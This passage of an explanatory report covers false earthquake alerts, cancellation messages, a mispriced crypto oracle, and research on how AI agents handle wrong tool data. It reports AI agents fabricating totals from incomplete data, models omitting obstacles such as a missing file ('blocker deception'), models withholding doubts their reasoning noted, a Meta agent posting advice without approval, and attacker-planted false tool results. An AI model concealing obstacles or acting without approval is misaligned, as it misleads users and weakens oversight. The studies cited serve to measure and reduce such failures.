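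Realistic tests are still necessary, because operators cannot learn from a message with impossible values whether a receiver would handle a real emergency. These tests are best run on a separate channel with no connection to the public. Test labels and impossible values prevent false alerts only if the receiver checks for them.

A label also doesn't help if the sender's own system releases a test by mistake. On 20 August 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) accidentally sent several test emails to disaster-response organisations, including local governments and news media, over seven minutes while it was updating the email system. JMA notified the recipients that afternoon and ruled out a cyberattack. The error came from maintenance on a system that had been working, as did the failure of the distance limit in October.

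### An automatic sale at the wrong price

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as software on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A borrower deposits one kind of token as security for a loan in another. If the value of the security falls too low, anyone can repay part of the loan and take security worth slightly more than they repaid. This process, called liquidation, protects the lenders, and bots compete to do it within seconds.

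On 15 February 2026, Moonwell switched to a new set of price feeds. One of them was for cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase that was worth about 1.12 ether, ether being the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. To get a price in dollars, the feed should have multiplied that ratio by the price of ether:

1.12 × about $1,960 = about $2,200

The new feed left out the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12, so loans with ample collateral appeared to have almost none. Bots took about 1,096 of the tokens held as collateral, worth roughly $2.4 million, and repaid only about a dollar of debt for each. Most of the borrowers' debt remained, now without collateral, and Moonwell put this unpaid debt at about $1.78 million.

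Moonwell's error, like the faulty software update that made a Japanese station exaggerate its readings in 2009, came from a change to a working system. It was much easier to catch, because the price appeared to have fallen by 99.95 percent while the price of ether had barely moved. Moonwell could have run the old and new feeds side by side for an hour before the switch. The software could also have blocked all liquidations after such a large fall until a second source confirmed the fall. The trains in Japan could start again once the alert was over, but Moonwell had no way to make the bots return the tokens.

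A limit on price changes can also do harm, because some collapses are real. In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. A widely used price feed stopped at about 11 cents while the market price kept falling. People bought LUNA for less than that, deposited it at the outdated price with a lending service called Venus, and borrowed more than the LUNA was worth. This left Venus with a shortfall of about $11 million.

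Venus got into trouble because it continued lending against a price that had stopped moving, much as JMA's software in 2025 continued calculating with frozen readings. A lending service that doubts a token's price should therefore stop new loans against that token as well as liquidations. Lenders still face some risk, because if the fall is real, the security loses value for as long as the pause lasts. The service therefore needs a second source that can establish within minutes whether the fall is real.

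## Taking back a false alert

Some false alerts will go out however good the checks are, and the sender then has to withdraw them. The withdrawal passes through the same carriers, apps and programs as the alert, and any of them can delay or lose it.

### Cancel and update messages

Many warning agencies publish alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a format that programs can read. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the industry standards body OASIS, requires every message to include its sender, identifier, sending time and type. An "Alert" gives first information, an "Update" replaces an earlier message and a "Cancel" withdraws one. Updates and cancellations refer to the earlier message by its sender, identifier and sending time.

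Suppose a county warning centre issues alert 17 at 10:00, telling people to leave the beach, with an expiry time of 11:00. At 10:06 the staff realise their mistake and send message 18, a "Cancel" message that references the county's alert 17 of 10:00. If a siren controller is still sounding alert 17 when it receives message 18, it stops the siren. A controller that never received alert 17 should store the cancellation in case the alert arrives late.

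If message 18 gets lost, the siren still stops at 11:00 because the alert expires then. A shorter expiry time would further limit the harm from a false alert, but the sender would have to keep renewing a real alert, and a lost renewal could end it too soon. CAP makes the expiry time optional. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient decides how long the alert lasts, so it may still be in force in one app after it has expired in another.

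Under the standard, a cancellation should also stop telephone systems that are still dialling, prompt broadcasters to announce it, and return highway signs to normal. But CAP offers several ways to end an alert, each with a different meaning. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that supply it with alerts, ranks letting an alert expire first, an update marked "All Clear" second, and a cancellation last. That order suits a danger that has passed. After a false alert, "All Clear" would be misleading, because CAP defines it to mean that the event no longer poses a threat. Notes from a 2014 meeting of the OASIS committee responsible for CAP describe "Cancel" as closer to "revoke" and list several points about its use that needed clarifying.

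A program needs the reason for a cancellation, because it should keep a real earthquake in its records and remove a false one. A required field with values such as "danger over" and "never happened" would supply that reason. The program also has to verify who sent the cancellation, since a forged one could cancel a real warning.

### Deleted earthquakes in a feed

A program that fetches a list of recent earthquakes from USGS every few minutes may never receive a cancellation, because a deleted earthquake is just missing from the next list. Since 2013, USGS has left deleted earthquakes out of its search results unless a program requests them. If the program requests a deleted earthquake by its identifier, the USGS server returns error code 409, "Conflict". With the "includedeleted" option, the program can get the entry itself, along with its status.

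A program that only adds new entries to its database will therefore keep a false earthquake indefinitely. It can't treat every missing entry as deleted either, because a real earthquake drops out of a one-hour list after an hour, or when a revision lowers its magnitude below the list's minimum. The program has to look up its stored earthquakes again by identifier and treat code 409 as a deletion. Software often responds to an error code by keeping its old copy and retrying later, which would preserve the false earthquake.

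Copies of the feed add further delay. TensorFeed's *USGS Recent Earthquakes* describes a service that repackages the data for AI agents and stores each list for 60 seconds to 15 minutes. An agent that used the list stored longest could read about a false earthquake up to 15 minutes after USGS deleted it.

USGS also sends subscribers notifications, including notices of deleted reports. On 29 and 30 May 2015, waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan led its systems to report several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, a seismologist quickly deleted the reports, but a fault in the distribution software kept the delete messages from reaching subscribers.

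A deletion can also be a mistake. On 24 August 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, California, and subscribers received a delete message. USGS restored the entry on its website about 39 minutes later, but its notification software sent updates only when the magnitude had changed significantly. The magnitude had not changed, so subscribers received no notice that the earthquake was real.

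Waiting for a seismologist to review each entry would avoid most of these errors but not all. In August 2010, staff at the University of Utah confirmed a false earthquake and took about 35 minutes to cancel it.

### The Yurekuru alert

On 1 August 2016, the faulty station at Futtsu produced a false forecast for Tokyo, which JMA cancelled in about 15 seconds. Users of Yurekuru, a phone app with at least five million downloads, still received an alert for a magnitude 9.1 earthquake. AFP's *False megaquake alert shakes Tokyo* (2016) reports that nearby phones with similar apps stayed silent. A JMA spokesman told AFP that the cancellation had not reached some app operators in time.

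A month later, RC Solution, the company that runs Yurekuru, explained that its staff had been handling cancellations by hand, after checking the facts with JMA. The magnitude 9.1 forecast had gone out at 17:09:14.6 and the cancellation at 17:09:19.0, so a person would have had only 4.4 seconds to telephone JMA and correct the app. From 1 September 2016, the app automatically marked cancelled alerts in red. Phones that had already received the false alert would still have sounded, but users would have found out sooner that it was false.

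Waiting for a second station would have been better still, because the cancellation would have arrived before the app sent an alert. Later that month, the Japan Meteorological Agency wrote to providers that some, which it did not name, had not followed its existing guidelines on single-station forecasts.

The Japan Meteorological Agency never cancelled the second false forecast, at 17:12, because its system stops processing an earthquake three minutes after the detection time. The message from Futtsu carried a wrong time that was already three minutes old. This caused the false forecast and also made the system stop processing the earthquake immediately after issuing it. The agency told its review panel that the missing cancellation had affected some train services.

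### How long corrections took

The table gives the time from each false alert to the first public correction.

| False alert | First correction | What the correction did not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Futtsu, 17:09, 2016 | 15 seconds | Some app users did not get it in time |
| Futtsu, 17:12, 2016 | None | No recipient got a cancellation |
| Japan, magnitude 7.8, 2013 | 4 minutes | It did not spread quickly or widely |
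| Japan, magnitude 9.9, 2026 | 8 minutes | Trains restarted only 7 to 12 minutes later |
| Northern California, 29 May 2015 | Within 15 minutes | Subscribers got no delete message |
| Hawaii, missile, 2018 | 13 minutes | Phones got no correction until 38 minutes |

Software could cancel the 17:09 forecast quickly because it only had to check whether a second station detected anything. A fast correction may still reach few people. In 2013 the Japan Meteorological Agency announced within four minutes that no station had recorded noticeable shaking, but it later acknowledged that it had failed to spread the news quickly and widely.

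### Reaching people, stopping actions and undoing them

To reach everyone who received a false alert, the sender should cancel it through at least the channel that carried it. JMA did this in October 2026, when it cancelled its magnitude 9.9 warning with another early-warning notification. 김 reports that some people asked for cancellations without the alarm sound. A quieter tone would frighten fewer people, but some of those taking cover might not notice it.

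The sender usually can't reach people who got the alert through someone else. The USGS explains in *Why do some earthquakes disappear from the map/list?* that its errors are harder to retract completely when feeds and social media redistribute them. If alerts pass through three organisations in turn and each forwards 90 percent of the cancellations it receives, only about 73 percent of cancellations reach the final recipients.

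Stopping an action in progress requires a record of which alert started it. JMA recommends that users of its forecasts release any controls they have applied when an alert is cancelled. Suppose a factory closes a gas valve because of alert 17, and a real alert, number 19, arrives a minute later. If the controller records only that the valve is closed, cancelling alert 17 will reopen it during a real earthquake. The controller has to keep a list of reasons for the closure and reopen the valve only when none remains.

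Completed actions are harder to deal with, because reversing them usually takes a new action with its own drawbacks. The trading agent that bought a stock because of a false price can sell it again, but only at the current price, which may be lower. If the agent hasn't found out why the first price was wrong, it could also base the sale on a false price.

### Retracted papers in language models

An AI model can retain a false claim long after its source has withdrawn it. Retracted scientific papers are a good test because journals withdraw them publicly, so researchers can check whether a model identifies them as retracted.

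*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online and that journals had retracted or others had questioned. The model assessed the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 gave relatively high scores. But the model might have had information about some retractions and left it out, since the task was to judge quality.

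Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models directly whether journals had retracted 161 of the papers. All 161 had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran without internet access and received each paper's title and abstract. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. Even when the models were right, they often gave the wrong reason.

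The models mostly failed on the same papers. All three missed 125 of the 161, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent. Asking a second model to check the first would therefore help less than you would expect from their separate error rates, just as a second station helps less if it shares a communications link with the first.

The models rarely made the opposite error: when Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had not retracted, they made only 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 answers. They could not have identified retractions by looking for mistakes, because in a separate test they claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the published papers. These results apply only to models working from memory. An agent with internet access can avoid relying on memory if it looks up a paper's status.

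Online chatbots have also relied on retracted work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. It proposes that tests of AI research systems include a score for this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

A perfect score is 1, but *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that retractions are so rare that a system that cites widely may score about 0.998 without checking for them. This inflates the score, just as counting every quiet minute as a success inflates a warning system's accuracy. A test made up of papers known to be retracted, like Thelwall's, is a much better measure of a system's ability to notice retractions.

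### Outdated facts in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions and retrieve those that seem relevant to a new request, but even a highly relevant note can be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 scenarios in which a later remark only implies that an earlier one is no longer true. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg.

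The researchers used three kinds of question for each scenario. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second was worded as if it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that a model could answer well only if it took the change into account.

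The best model without a separate memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for GPT-5.4. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, Gemini correctly answered 92 percent of the direct questions but only 30 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact. When the change affected the old fact only indirectly, these figures fell to 69 and 14 percent. Newer models may do better.

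The systems often found the new information but failed to use it. With a memory system called LightMem, a smaller model retrieved the new remark for 77.5 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact. It still answered 99 percent of those wrongly. When LightMem first stored a new remark, it found the corresponding old note in 60.5 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those notes for updating.

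Chao and colleagues then built a system that, as soon as new information arrives, decides which old notes to retire. With the same small model, the overall score rose from 8.7 to 68 percent. Retractions should be easier to handle than these scenarios because they state explicitly that something was wrong. But they don't list the conclusions an agent has drawn from the error, and the weak results for indirect changes suggest that agents will miss many of those conclusions.

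Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a method for finding those conclusions. The method links each memory to the memories that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the method follows the links and marks each dependent memory as needing verification or as useful only for history. It also checks whether a question assumes a fact that is no longer true.

In 300 questions about 100 cases, the method made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of the benefit came from checking the questions. Without that step, errors on questions with an outdated assumption rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When the method did not follow the links, total errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The cases were too small to test the links properly, because each had only six old memories and the model could see up to five entries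 at once. The researchers also supplied the links, whereas a working agent would have to create them.

A system that overwrote old memories answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, because it had destroyed the information it needed. An agent should therefore keep a retracted item and label it as withdrawn. Otherwise it can't explain why it acted, and it may accept the same item as new if a delayed copy arrives.

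### Tracing actions to their sources

To act on a retraction, an agent needs a record of where each piece of data came from and what it led to. Suppose the trading agent receives the false price of $48.50 for a stock that closed at $50, buys $100 worth, writes a note and asks another agent to investigate. The provider then corrects the price to $49.80.

| Item | Source | What to do after the correction |
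|---|---|---|
| Quote: $48.50 | Price feed, with identifier and time | Label as withdrawn |
| Result: down 3 percent | The quote and yesterday's close | Recalculate: down 0.4 percent |
| Order: buy $100 | The result and the owner's 2 percent rule | Cancel if still open, otherwise tell the owner |
| Note: "fell 3 percent today" | The result | Correct |
| Request: find out why the stock fell | The note | Send the other agent a cancellation |

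The other agent can act on that cancellation only if the original request had an identifier and the agent kept its own record. If it received only the sentence "the stock fell 3 percent today", nothing connects its work to the withdrawn quote. Someone who saw an earthquake alert on social media has the same problem.

A conclusion may also have a second source. If a separate provider had correctly reported a 3 percent fall, the result would stand without the withdrawn quote. Truth maintenance systems, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, store the reasons for each conclusion and withdraw it only when no valid reason remains. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a descendant of these systems, but it marks a dependent memory as doubtful even if another source supports it. That is reasonable if the agent then checks the memory, but wasteful if the agent discards it.

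Recording what a language model relied on is harder than recording what a formula used. The result in the table has two inputs, which are easy to list. A model that reads 40 documents before placing an order may have used one of them or all of them. Software can log every document the model read, but then retracting any one of them would cast doubt on the order. Asking the model which documents mattered gives a shorter list, but the model may leave out one that influenced it. For actions that are hard to undo, such as orders and payments, the tool could require the agent to supply the identifiers of the data that justify the action. The software could then check that the data support the action and have not been withdrawn, and store the identifiers with the transaction.

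## How AI agents respond to wrong data

An agent can undo the effects of a false value only after it learns that the value is false. Many errors are never retracted, so the agent has to notice them itself. *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) tested whether models notice errors from faulty tools, including a calculator that gave wrong answers without an error message. The models often accepted the wrong output. In 2026, researchers ran much larger experiments on agents that use several tools in a row.

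### Success with correct and with wrong data

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, stopped nine e-commerce workflows, already in use on an industrial platform, at chosen points. They compared how the agent finished the task after receiving the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an error message at each point. In their example of a plausible wrong value, a viewer mostly watches local football, but a profile tool reports the viewer's interest as "blockchain" after one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens.

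The test covered 167 such points and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, agents completed 72 to 83 percent of tasks with the correct value, 51 to 56 percent after an error message, and 28 to 40 percent after a wrong value. They did worse with wrong data than with no data, even though the researchers had designed every case so that the agent could recover by calling the tool again.

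Other experiments altered the results agents received. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents small, correct tables of sales, stock or clinic data but changed what the analysis tool returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had agents look up a fact and use it in a calculation, and falsified both results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used 24 tasks such as booking travel or managing files, and in some runs altered one result, such as by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

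| Study | Agents | Success with correct data | Success with wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 models | 72–83% | 28–40% |
| Tao and Yin | A GPT model in 3 agent frameworks | 92–99% | 59–67% |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 models | 98–99% | 20–26% |
| Kraishan | 6 models | 63% | 60% |

Tao and Yin's figures understate the damage, because in 14 to 26 percent of the runs the agent never received an altered result. Kraishan found a small difference mostly because of how success was measured. Kraishan counted a run as successful if it left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as an ordinary run by the same model, and two ordinary runs matched only 63 percent of the time. An agent that read a false account balance and reported it to the user would still have counted as successful.

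### Noticing, checking and telling the user

In Kraishan's study, agents treated the result as a problem in 91 percent of runs with an error message, 59 percent of runs with a plausible wrong value, and 27 percent of runs where the tool had worked correctly. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it identified the anomaly and acted on it, and their figure for wrong values was 21 to 34 percent. The two results are closer than they look, since subtracting the 27 percent of false alarms from Kraishan's 59 percent leaves 32 percent.

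An agent's false reports of problems matter because most tool results are correct. If 1 result in 100 were wrong, only about 2 percent of the problems reported by an agent with Kraishan's rates would be real. For the same reason, most alarms from a good detector can be false when real events are rare.

Noticing an error was often not enough to fix it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that noticed a wrong value completed 66 percent of tasks if they called the tool again and 39 percent if they did not. They called it again in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs. The tool returned the correct value in 87 of those 147 runs and did not repeat the false one in any of them. Some agents corrected an error but did not stick to the correction. One worked out the right timestamps for a video and used them in its next step, but then changed its definition of the "opening warm-up" and picked the wrong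 comment.

Agents also left their doubts out of their answers. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models false results from a web search or an arithmetic program. When the models repeated the false content, they warned the user in 4.2 percent of answers, or 1.5 percent excluding one model that gave warnings unusually often. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these two models gave the user a false calculation result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 percent of the time. It included the correct value in 64 to 73 percent of those runs.

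An agent that cannot get reliable data can also stop and admit it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer 46 percent of the time, gave a false one 17 percent of the time, and otherwise reported failure or gave no result. The kind of fault made a large difference:

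| What the tool returned | Correct answer | False answer | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or misleading data, with no warning | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Garbled output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| A timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| A refusal of access | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents gave the fewest correct answers when they were denied access to data, but they gave less than half as many false answers as when the data was incomplete. Denied access is therefore safer than incomplete data for an agent that places orders or sends alerts.

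### Why a plausible value gets through

An agent can recognise an error message by reading it, but it can recognise a wrong value only by comparing it with something else. Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of a result's content by changing only that content at the same point in the same tasks. Agents gave false answers in 35 percent of runs when the result was misleading partial data, 20 percent when it was empty and 16 percent when it was an explicit refusal.

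The software between the tool and the model usually adds no warning. *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a study of how failures reach agents, includes a survey from October 2026 of four widely used programs for running models and two gateways that pass requests to them. None of the six rewrote or annotated failed tool results. Some agent frameworks retry a failed tool or add advice, but they do neither when a tool returns a wrong value in the right format, because that does not count as a failure.

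Agents also handle old, contradictory and missing data poorly. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents in 120 scenarios. The agents handled 92 percent of visible tool failures acceptably, but only 48 percent of cases in which the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. When asked for the current population of India, three of the five gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion as current, although the result included the year. The other two gave 2024 figures of about 1.43 billion. Agents had the most difficulty with empty results, because they tended to conclude that what they were looking for did not exist. An agent that made this mistake with a broken earthquake feed would report that there had been no earthquakes.

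Models also rely on tools more than they should. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models false tool results on questions each model could answer correctly without tools. On average, the models replaced their correct answer with the false result in 56 percent of cases for search and 34 percent for arithmetic. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) gave up correct answers after a false search result 33 to 40 percent of the time.

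Whether an AI model accepts wrong data can depend on where the data comes from. Six models accepted false arithmetic 40 percent of the time when it came from their own code tool, but only 2 percent of the time when the user supplied the same output. This is strong evidence that the models deferred to the tool, but it isn't conclusive because the two set-ups also differed in which tools the models could use. The models accepted about three quarters of false search results, whether these came from a tool or the user.

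Wrong categories are harder to spot than wrong numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents noticed 34 percent of wrong numbers but only 10 to 12 percent of wrong categories, such as "blockchain" for the football viewer. A category can be normal in itself and wrong only for a particular customer. The false report of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada was believable in the same way.

### How an error spreads through later steps

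A wrong value becomes an input to the agent's next step, and later steps can hide where it came from. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' test completed 31 percent of tasks when the wrong value came early, 38 percent when it came in the middle and 40 percent when it came late. They noticed early errors more often, but early errors also left more steps in which to use the false value. The late figure comes from only 13 cases, so the difference between middle and late means little.

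An agent can also make a small fault worse. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, calls this "silent amplification". If a database returns only the first part of a long list, the omission is fairly harmless, but an agent that treats the list as complete may conclude that a substance has no known side effects.

Two errors in a row do more damage than one. In Yang and colleagues' combined tasks, an agent reached the right answer only if it rejected both the false fact and the false calculation. In one pair of tools, agents accepted the two false results 49 and 55 percent of the time. If those decisions were independent, the share of runs that avoided both errors would be

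(1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.55) = 0.23

or 23 percent. For the other pair, with rates of 63 and 53 percent, it would be 17 percent. The actual success rates were between 20 and 26 percent, so simple multiplication explains most of the fall from 98 percent.

### Does reasoning or a reminder help?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which should give them a chance to question a result. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing this step raised the share of false answers from 17 to 26 percent. Yang and colleagues likewise found that two Qwen models accepted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned first. Kraishan, however, found that reasoning models were 9 percentage points less likely than ordinary models from the same family to treat a faulty result as a problem, and no more likely to recover.

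Part of the disagreement may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. An agent counted as having noticed a fault only if it said so in its written output, so a model that spotted the problem and worked around it without comment would have counted as missing it. This explanation would fit Kraishan's finding that reasoning models changed their next action more often, but it cannot explain why they did not recover more often.

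Telling agents to be careful has had little effect. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 60 percent of wrong values, compared with 61 percent without it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. This reduced false answers overall from 17 to 14 percent but did not reduce them when data was incomplete, because an agent that has not detected the missing rows has no reason to treat its answer as invented.

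More specific instructions worked somewhat better. When Yang and colleagues told six models to resolve conflicts with further tool calls, acceptance of false arithmetic fell from 40 to 30 percent and of false search results from 75 to 70 percent, with no loss of accuracy on correct data. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced acceptance of false search results further, to 68 percent. But this involved the same trade-off as between missed alarms and false alarms, because the models also rejected some good data, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94 to 91 percent.

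Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to monitor the agent, and code that compared the agent's final answer with what the tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 46 to 56 percent, and false ones fell from 17 to 11 percent. When the data was incomplete, 32 percent of answers were still false, down from 38 percent. The monitor intervened only after a visible error, and a total calculated from half the rows gives no sign of one because it matches the rows the agent received.

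### Guessing and unreported obstacles

An agent that receives no usable data may fill the gap from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures a related tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, counted only over the questions it fails to answer correctly.

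By this measure, even leading models often guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rate covers only the questions a model gets wrong or declines, so it doesn't measure how often users see a false answer. A model that answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy in September, and guessed wrong on half of the rest would give a false answer to about one question in six. The lowest rate that month was 1 percent, for a very small model that presumably declined most questions. The test also measures knowledge, not tool use, so a low rate does not show that a model would flag a false price.

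OpenAI has tested whether its models report obstacles that keep them from doing their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

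An agent can detect a missing file, so these omissions are failures to report the problem, and better detection of bad data would not fix them. The user gets a report that looks finished and has no reason to ask which files it covers.

### Planted false data

Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false search results more often when the error was believable, and an attacker can choose a believable error. Models accepted 68 percent of false results when the false value was a reasonable alternative, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They accepted 37 percent when it was an invented name or an implausible number, and 13 percent when it belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. Earlier work, including *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), had also found agents highly vulnerable to manipulated tool responses.

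An attacker may also be able to falsify the data an agent uses to check its answer. Tao and Yin first altered only one tool result per run. Doing each task twice and keeping the second answer raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89 to 100 percent, because the tool usually returned correct data by the second attempt. In a separate test on public tables, they controlled what data the second attempt received. When the data was correct, agents that started again answered all 48 cases correctly, and agents that reviewed their earlier work answered 47 correctly. When the relevant data was still false, neither group answered any case correctly.

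In another 1,572 trials, any result could be false. In 101 of these, the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned altered data, so the agent may have reasoned well from the data it had.

A second source protects less against deliberate tampering than against accidental faults. Two price services with unrelated faults will seldom be wrong at once by accident, but an attacker who can alter both can make them agree on a false price. The attacker can also wait until the agent is about to make a large trade, while an accidental fault would coincide with one only by chance. A second source still helps if it is much harder for the same attacker to alter.

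Agents seem to resist hidden commands better than false facts. In Mazumder and Lia's scenarios, agents correctly handled 92 percent of the security cases and 48 percent of the cases with bad data. Most of the security cases involved hidden instructions or attempts to extract data. Developers have probably put more work into defending against hidden commands. The security cases also included invented facts, which agents nearly always declined to repeat, so the difference depends partly on how believable each scenario was.

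### From experiments to real use

These experiments measure what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) gives some indication. An automatic checker flagged 0.8 percent of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and most of the flagged responses came from 54 of the tools. Some flags may have been mistaken, and the checker also missed many faults. In a test with errors copied from real production incidents, it caught 83 percent of those that broke a rule about structured values but only 22 percent of those inside plausible text.

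Suppose that a share f of tool results is wrong, that the agent accepts a share a of the wrong ones, and that it makes n calls. If the faults are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong result is

P = 1 − (1 − f a)ⁿ

With f at 0.8 percent, a at 40 percent and 50 calls, P is about 15 percent. An agent working through a long task could therefore often pick up an error even though each result is very likely to be right. Real faults tend to cluster in a few bad tools, so some agents would meet far more of them and others almost none.

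Not every accepted error does harm. Zhang and colleagues chose values that mattered, and 87 percent of the errors would have changed the task's result. In one of the others, a tool gave a viewer's average watch time as 77 seconds instead of 64, but the rule depended only on whether it was above 60. But ordinary measures of success can miss harm. In the production-incident test in *Outcome Monitors*, false values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

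These experiments could overstate or understate how badly agents handle wrong data in real use. A company may validate data before its agent receives it, and the models in these six studies are older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may cope better, since the two leading commercial models in Zhang and colleagues' test kept about 52 percent of their normal success when the data was wrong, compared with 39 percent for the others. But most of the tests used one fault at a time, and a second call would often have corrected it, whereas a real feed can stay wrong for hours. No laboratory test shows whether the person who receives the answer will catch the error.

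### When people follow an agent's wrong advice

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent posted its advice on the forum without approval. The advice was flawed and an engineer followed it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Employees without authorisation could then access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

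Requiring the agent to ask before posting might have prevented this, but only if the engineer had recognised that the advice was wrong. The case shows what can happen after an agent gives bad advice, but it is not evidence about bad data, because the reports do not establish why the advice was wrong.

The Amazon case has a clearer link to faulty data. After several outages of Amazon's shopping site and app, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone had deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

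It is unclear how much damage that advice did. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that one of the outages blocked checkout, account access and prices for about six hours, but Amazon described the incidents as separate and unrelated, so the advice may have caused a smaller outage. Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about how much AI contributed overall. The account of the wiki page comes from Amazon, which had an interest in showing that its AI had not written the faulty code.

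If that account is right, the page was out of date, like the 2011 census figure. An engineer who opened it might have seen an old date or a reference to a system that no longer existed. The AI tool may have removed those clues when it turned the page into new advice. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, but the same thing could happen with other old pages unless the tool shows the engineer where its advice came from and how old the source is.

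## Which warning-system safeguards work for AI agents

A water utility might have an AI agent that reads an earthquake feed and can slow the pumps, close the outlet valve of a 500,000-gallon tank, or drain the tank. The tank is old and might collapse in a strong earthquake if it is full. Utilities can already automate the milder steps. *ShakeAlert and Water Systems* (2023), by the Pacific Northwest water industry association PNWS-AWWA, lists slowing pumps and partly closing reservoir valves among the actions that a ShakeAlert message can start.

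The agent would have very little time to act. KIRO 7's *Sammamish Utility first to install earthquake early warning technology* describes a simulation at a Washington State water district in which the warning came 15 seconds ahead and the pumps were off with nine seconds left. Tao and Yin's agents took an average of 17 seconds to do a small data task with altered tool results, and 36 seconds when they did it twice. A single yes-or-no decision would be faster, but even if it took five seconds, it would use a third of the 15-second warning.

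The utility should therefore make urgent decisions by fixed rules that engineers have agreed in advance. These rules should run in the harness, the ordinary code that carries out the agent's tool calls. The agent can do less urgent work, such as comparing sources, looking for leaks and proposing when to restart the pumps.

### What a second source adds

Suppose an alert means a 9 percent chance of damaging shaking at the utility, as in the earlier base-rate example. The utility also has its own accelerometer, which detects 95 percent of damaging earthquakes and triggers falsely 1 percent of the time. If it triggers too, and its errors are unrelated to those of the feed, the odds become

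(0.09 / 0.91) × (0.95 / 0.01) = 9.4

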